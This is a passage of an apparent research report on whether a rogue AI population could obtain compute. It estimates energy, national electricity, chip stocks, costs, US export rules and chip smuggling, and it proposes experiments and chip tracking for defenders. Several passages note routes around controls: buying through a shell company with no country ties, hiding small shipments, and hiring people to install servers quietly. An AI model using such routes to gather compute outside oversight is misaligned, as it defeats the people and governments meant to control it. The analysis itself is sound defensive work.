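If the three cards drew their rated 575 watts each, BloomBee used about 26 joules per token on the slowest links and 15 on the fastest network. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model, uses as little as 1.3 joules per token on a GB300 rack, including cooling. Faster home connections would therefore cut BloomBee's energy per token by less than half. The rest of the gap comes from consumer hardware, small batches and less efficient software.

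Large open-weight models are especially poorly suited to consumer machines. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a small mixture-of-experts model on a laptop and on a circuit board with 8 gigabytes of memory. The model uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters per token, but it filled the board's memory. On the board, it was also 31% slower than an ordinary model with one billion parameters and used about twice the energy per token. They tested only one mixture-of-experts model, but the memory problem applies to all such models.

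Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 49 RTX 5090s. If each hop between cards took 20 milliseconds, a token would need about a second to pass through the chain. The cards could serve many agents at once, but each agent would take nearly 12 days to write a million tokens, compared with eight hours at 35 tokens a second. If one machine dropped out, the chain could be interrupted unless another machine held the same layers.

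*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that each extra stage over a slow link adds more time than it saves. Its system for volunteer GPUs uses as few stages as possible, keeps each copy of the model within one region, and adds copies to serve more requests. Taken to its limit, this approach means running a smaller model that fits entirely on each machine.

*PolyLink* (2025) gives results for that arrangement. An RTX 4090 in Hong Kong ran a 14-billion-parameter model at 56 tokens a second. An Apple M3 Pro in Shenzhen ran a 7-billion-parameter model at 18 tokens a second and failed to complete 5% of its requests. A rogue population could use such machines for simple, repetitive work, but the machines would not run agents comparable to those in the Kimi K3 estimates.

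### Two experiments on scattered hardware

To test how much a population loses by spreading out, researchers could give 1,000 agents running Kimi K3.1 Pro the same long tasks twice. The agents would run first on racks in one building, then on about 60 single servers in different cities, each limited to 10 megabits a second for traffic with the others. If the scattered agents completed nearly as many tasks, defenders could not rely on looking for fast links to find a rogue population. If they completed far fewer while writing at the same speed, cooperation among agents would need more data than the estimates for text suggest.

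A larger test of training would be for a developer to train a trillion-parameter model across eight one-megawatt sites connected by 10-gigabit internet lines, and compare it with a model trained on the same data at one site. At $2 per H100-hour, the distributed run would cost about $6 million. If it needed only 1.5 times as much computation as the single-site run, a rogue population could train a model of Kimi K2's class without a large site or private fibre. If it needed much more than that, the population would have to gather its chips in one place to pretrain a model of that size, even if its agents ran elsewhere.

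## How many countries could supply each size of facility

Almost every country generates enough electricity for a one-megawatt site, but few could easily power a gigawatt campus. A reasonable rule for counting the countries that could supply each size is that a single facility may use at most 5% of a country's average generation. AI data centres in the United States may together need about that share of US generation by late 2027.

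*Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) analyses electricity generation data for 215 countries and territories from Ember, an energy research group. The data run to 2025 for 91 of them, which account for 93% of the world's electricity, and to 2024 for most of the others. Without dependent territories such as Hong Kong and Puerto Rico, the data cover 188 countries, including Taiwan, Kosovo and Palestine.

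A ten-megawatt facility running at full power all year uses 87,600 megawatt-hours. To keep that within 5% of its electricity generation, a country has to generate at least 20 times as much, or 1.75 terawatt-hours a year. The table shows how many countries meet this 5% limit for each size of facility, and how many meet a stricter and a looser limit.

| Facility | Generation needed under the 5% rule | Countries at 1% | Countries at 5% | Countries at 10% |
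|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 0.18 TWh a year | 154 | 175 | 182 |
| 10 MW | 1.75 TWh a year | 111 | 141 | 154 |
| 100 MW | 17.5 TWh a year | 41 | 87 | 111 |
| 1 GW | 175 TWh a year | 5 | 27 | 41 |

Under the 5% rule, Djibouti and Sierra Leone could only just supply a one-megawatt facility, while Samoa and Dominica could not. Malawi could supply ten megawatts, but Suriname falls just short. Cambodia and Iceland could supply 100 megawatts, and Sri Lanka narrowly misses. Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates are the smallest electricity producers that could supply a gigawatt, with Poland and Sweden just below the threshold.

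The choice of rule matters most for the largest facilities. At 1%, only China, the United States, India, Russia and Japan could power a gigawatt campus. At 10%, the list extends as far as Chile, Colombia and Kuwait. For a one-megawatt site, the same change adds only 28 countries, most very small.

Average generation is a rough guide to what a country could spare. A country with frequent blackouts may have no spare power, and a large site also needs a strong grid connection in one place. Average generation can also understate the available power, because some countries import much of their electricity and operators can install their own generators. Luxembourg fails the ten-megawatt test because it generates only 1.5 terawatt-hours a year, although it could buy more from its neighbours.

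By the same rule, 131 countries could power 100,000 agents that together need 24 megawatts, the middle case for an open-weight model with long contexts. If each agent runs a large frontier model and the population needs 270 megawatts, 57 countries could power them. If chips' energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a ten-megawatt site will match the computing capacity of today's 100-megawatt site in just under seven years, and the number of countries able to power that capacity will rise from 87 to 141.

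### Where the large sites are

Electricity only partly explains where companies have built AI data centres. Under the 5% rule, 75 countries could power the 150-megawatt site where xAI trained Grok 4, but most of them have no AI site of that size.

More than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction worldwide in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Together they have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. Only three of the top 60 were in China, which generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

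Estimates for large GPU clusters show the same concentration. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of their total performance, China had 15%, and all other countries combined had about 10%. Germany, Japan and France had long led in scientific supercomputing but played only a marginal role in AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that the share owned by governments and universities had shrunk as companies built larger machines.

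Several other countries want to catch up. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique by the Washington think tank CSIS of an earlier US export rule, described Malaysia as on track to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026. It also listed India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose AI plans depended on getting more computing power. All six generate enough electricity for a 100-megawatt site under the 5% rule, and all but Singapore generate enough for a one-gigawatt site.

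Small sites are already more widespread, including in countries that are not among the leading AI powers. Operators in Belgium and Bulgaria have run models with a trillion parameters or more on single servers, and South Korea planned a training run that needed a little over a megawatt.

### How many accelerators each country has

In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of where AI chips end up, based on customs records and domestic production. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% is in the rest of the world.

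Liang reports that the 12 million H100-equivalents at the largest sites are about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Projecting from sales gives a similar total. Manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and growth at the 3.3-fold annual rate that Emberson found would have brought this to about 40 million by the end of July. If the total is 44 million, the share held by countries other than the United States and China is about eight million.

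How many of those countries have a given number of chips depends on how evenly the eight million chips are spread among them. The table compares two assumptions. In the concentrated case, each country has 20% fewer chips than the country ranked just above it, and the largest holder among them has 1.6 million H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total. In the even case, countries hold chips in proportion to the electricity they generate. Both columns also count the United States and China.

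| National stock | Countries, concentrated case | Countries, even case |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 H100-equivalents | 36 | 139 |
| At least 10,000 | 25 | 82 |
| At least 100,000 | 15 | 23 |

The even case counts too many countries as having the larger stocks. It gives Russia and Iran more than 100,000 H100-equivalents each, despite US export controls. It also gives Malaysia fewer than that, despite its many data centres. The concentrated case probably counts too few countries at the 1,000 level, since a thousand H100s fill 125 servers, which a large university or a telephone company could own. A fair guess is that 15 to 20 countries have 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 30 have 10,000, and 50 or more have 1,000.

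These stocks are growing quickly. If world capacity rises 3.3-fold in a year and every country keeps its share, five or six more countries qualify at each level in the concentrated case.

A chip's location also does not determine who controls it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of the capacity in smaller countries may therefore belong to American companies, which can watch for misuse and switch the machines off. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the researcher Lennart Heim points out that people can log in to AI chips remotely, so a company can build in one country and work from another. Someone in a country with no accelerators could therefore still rent them elsewhere.

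The size of the stock also limits how many large sites the rest of the world could fill. At about 640,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, eight million would fill 12 one-gigawatt campuses, 125 sites of 100 megawatts, or 1,250 sites of ten megawatts. Outside the United States and China, 25 countries have enough electricity for a one-gigawatt campus, but there are too few chips for all of them to fill one. There would be enough chips for smaller sites, but only if they were spread much more evenly than they are.

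### What each size of facility costs

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle campus at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $32 million per megawatt, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. The table applies these figures to smaller sites to give rough prices. It also gives the price of renting the same number of chips for a year at the 2024 rate of about $2 per H100-hour.

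| Facility | H100-equivalents | Cost to build | Cost to rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 640 | $32 million | $11 million |
| 10 MW | 6,400 | $320 million | $110 million |
| 100 MW | 64,000 | $3.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 1 GW | 640,000 | $32 billion | $11 billion |

A single server with eight H100s would cost about $400,000 at the same rate. One campus is weak evidence for a general price, but a forecast in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is of the same order of magnitude. The paper forecasts that the leading machine of 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware and need nine gigawatts, which is about $22 million per megawatt, excluding land and buildings.

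Smaller buyers may pay more per chip because they get no bulk discount. They can save on construction by putting their servers in an existing data centre, which is practical for one megawatt but not for a gigawatt. Rental prices may also have risen since 2024. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned in May that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists.

Few companies, and few governments outside the largest economies, could spend $32 billion on the largest site. Almost any government and many private firms could afford $32 million for the smallest. Malawi generates enough electricity for the ten-megawatt site, but its $320 million cost would be a very large public investment for a country that poor. A foreign company could pay for the site instead, as foreign companies do for data centres in many countries.

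A rogue AI that grew from a few rented servers would not need the full cost of a site at the outset.

### How US export rules treat small and large orders

American companies design most of the world's AI accelerators, so US export rules affect buyers almost everywhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these rules and measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is based on their arithmetic speed.

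The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and would have directly capped chip imports by those in the middle tier, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million TPP per country between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Those chips would need about 85 megawatts of facility power, so a country could have equipped eight ten-megawatt sites but less than a tenth of a gigawatt campus.

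BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The new rule BIS issued at the same time depends less on how many chips a country imports and more on who will use them. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will support a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

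Rhodium Group's figures imply about 15,800 TPP per H100, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. These chips would need about 1.3 megawatts and cost roughly $38 million. Newer chips such as the B200 would need about 0.8 megawatts for the same computing capacity. A data centre that provides less computing capacity than this to such companies falls below the threshold, although BIS can add up the capacity of linked data centres.

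Direct sales to these companies come under older controls. In May 2026, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement applies to them wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell to a Chinese firm's European subsidiary, just as it does to sell to the parent. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for some exports to China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

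Another part of the November rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, and owners need one to transfer them within the country. American companies are exempt if they file reports. EconoTimes mentions no minimum quantity, so a small order may need a licence too.

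The rule is mainly aimed at China. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes it as an attempt to close a loophole that Chinese firms had used in Southeast Asia, where the data-centre industry is booming. CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026) reported that the Singaporean government was still working out how the rule would affect local companies. The rule takes effect once the US government publishes it in the Federal Register, and the version that BIS posted in mid-November left that date blank.

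These rules leave most countries in the count. Excluding the five higher-risk countries, all of which could power a ten-megawatt site, reduces the total from 141 to 136. Older controls cover more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Heim says the United States added in 2023. Even if licences ruled out 50 of the 141, about 90 would remain. In a country without a licence requirement, the November rule doesn't limit how many chips a buyer can import for its own use, provided the buyer has no ties to China or another embargoed country.

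A rogue AI acting through a shell company might therefore easily satisfy the rules. The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check who owns and controls their customers, which could expose a shell company. But the checks are for links to particular countries, and a company run by an AI might have none.

### What smuggling reveals about enforcement

The best evidence on whether the rules hold in practice comes from China, where demand for banned chips is high. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Juniewicz counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents mentioned in indictments and investigative reporting by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself. Since much smuggling goes undetected, Juniewicz gave a median estimate of 660,000 for the true total, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third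 of all China's computing capacity.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites another estimate of the same order of magnitude, that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figures are not directly comparable because this one counts chips of all types rather than H100-equivalents.

Trade records suggest that chips may be smuggled into China through Malaysia. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that Chinese customs counted $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Stewart notes that the servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would be 21,000 to 40,000 machines. Stewart cautions that the mismatch does not prove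 smuggling, though it fits the pattern of established cases.

Individual companies can also be very large buyers. Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, that would be about 90,000 H100-equivalents. According to press reports, Megaspeed is the largest importer of Nvidia products in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found that its owners may have ties to China, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of smuggling.

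Enforcement has therefore failed to stop hundreds of thousands of chips. A ten-megawatt site needs 6,400 H100-equivalents, about 1% of Juniewicz's median estimate. The low end of the estimate's range would fill 45 such sites. Small shipments should also be easier to hide, because a single server fits in a van.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to close most of their gap with the largest American companies. A gigawatt campus needs 640,000 H100-equivalents in one place, nearly as many as smugglers probably brought into China over several years.

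A rogue AI might not do as well as Chinese buyers, who had billions of dollars, established trading companies and customers in China who could receive the goods openly. An AI would have to hire people to order the servers, install them and keep quiet. But it would need far fewer chips, and in many countries it could buy them legally.

### Whether scarce chips keep the field narrow

People who think many countries could host AI agents can point to electricity and price. Under the 5% rule, 141 countries could power a ten-megawatt site, and renting the chips for one costs about $110 million a year. The site would use 0.015% of the world's accelerators. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, enough for more than 300 such sites. Today's chips will also become cheap as companies replace them, and older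 chips can still run open-weight models.

However, a country with enough electricity may still be unable to buy the chips. CNAS argues that chip production began to limit AI growth in 2026 because manufacturers need years to add capacity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that demand still exceeds supply, even at tens of thousands of dollars per chip. During a shortage, manufacturers have reason to serve their largest customers first, so a new buyer in a small country may have to wait or pay more. CNAS also thinks the shortage gives the United States more leverage over who gets the chips.

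Countries cut off from American chips have few alternatives. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. This shortage seriously hinders building gigawatt campuses but matters much less for small sites. If Nvidia sold ten million H100-equivalents in a year, 1% of that would fill 15 ten-megawatt sites.

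A shortage of accelerators therefore restricts large facilities more than small ones. A one-gigawatt campus needs $32 billion and 8% of all the accelerators outside the United States and China. Probably no more than a handful of countries besides those two could equip one soon, although 25 have the electricity. For a ten-megawatt site, about 30 countries already have the 10,000 H100-equivalents, and most of the others that could power one would have to import chips. A shortage may delay those imports or raise their price, but these countries need too few chips to be excluded for long.

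Almost any country could host a one-megawatt site within a year or two if someone there had the money, although countries under embargo would have to smuggle the chips or buy them from China. The site needs 640 H100-equivalents, or 80 servers of eight GPUs, at a cost of about $32 million. Companies and universities buy equipment on that scale without attracting much attention.

### Counting chips instead of inferring them

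Better national chip counts would narrow these estimates the most. Customs records show where chips first arrive but can miss re-exports, so a better count would also need to cover those, along with who owns the chips and how many are at each site. If about 80 countries have 10,000 H100-equivalents, a ten-megawatt rogue site could already be in almost any country with a developed data-centre industry. If only 25 do, inspectors could concentrate on those countries and on large new shipments to the rest.

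Governments could collect part of this information from the chips themselves. Tavenner describes a study of location verification, a group of methods that help regulators determine where a chip is. By checking a random sample of exported chips, governments could estimate directly how many had moved, instead of inferring it from court cases and mismatched trade records.

Test purchases would show how hard it is to obtain a small number of servers. Researchers could set up ordinary companies in 20 countries, have each try to buy ten servers and then 100, and record the price, the waiting time and any questions suppliers ask about the intended use. If most of the companies received 100 servers within a few months, shortages and export rules would not be much of a barrier to a one-megawatt site. If suppliers refused most of them, the number of countries that already have chips would be a better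 guide to how many could supply such a site than the number with enough electricity.
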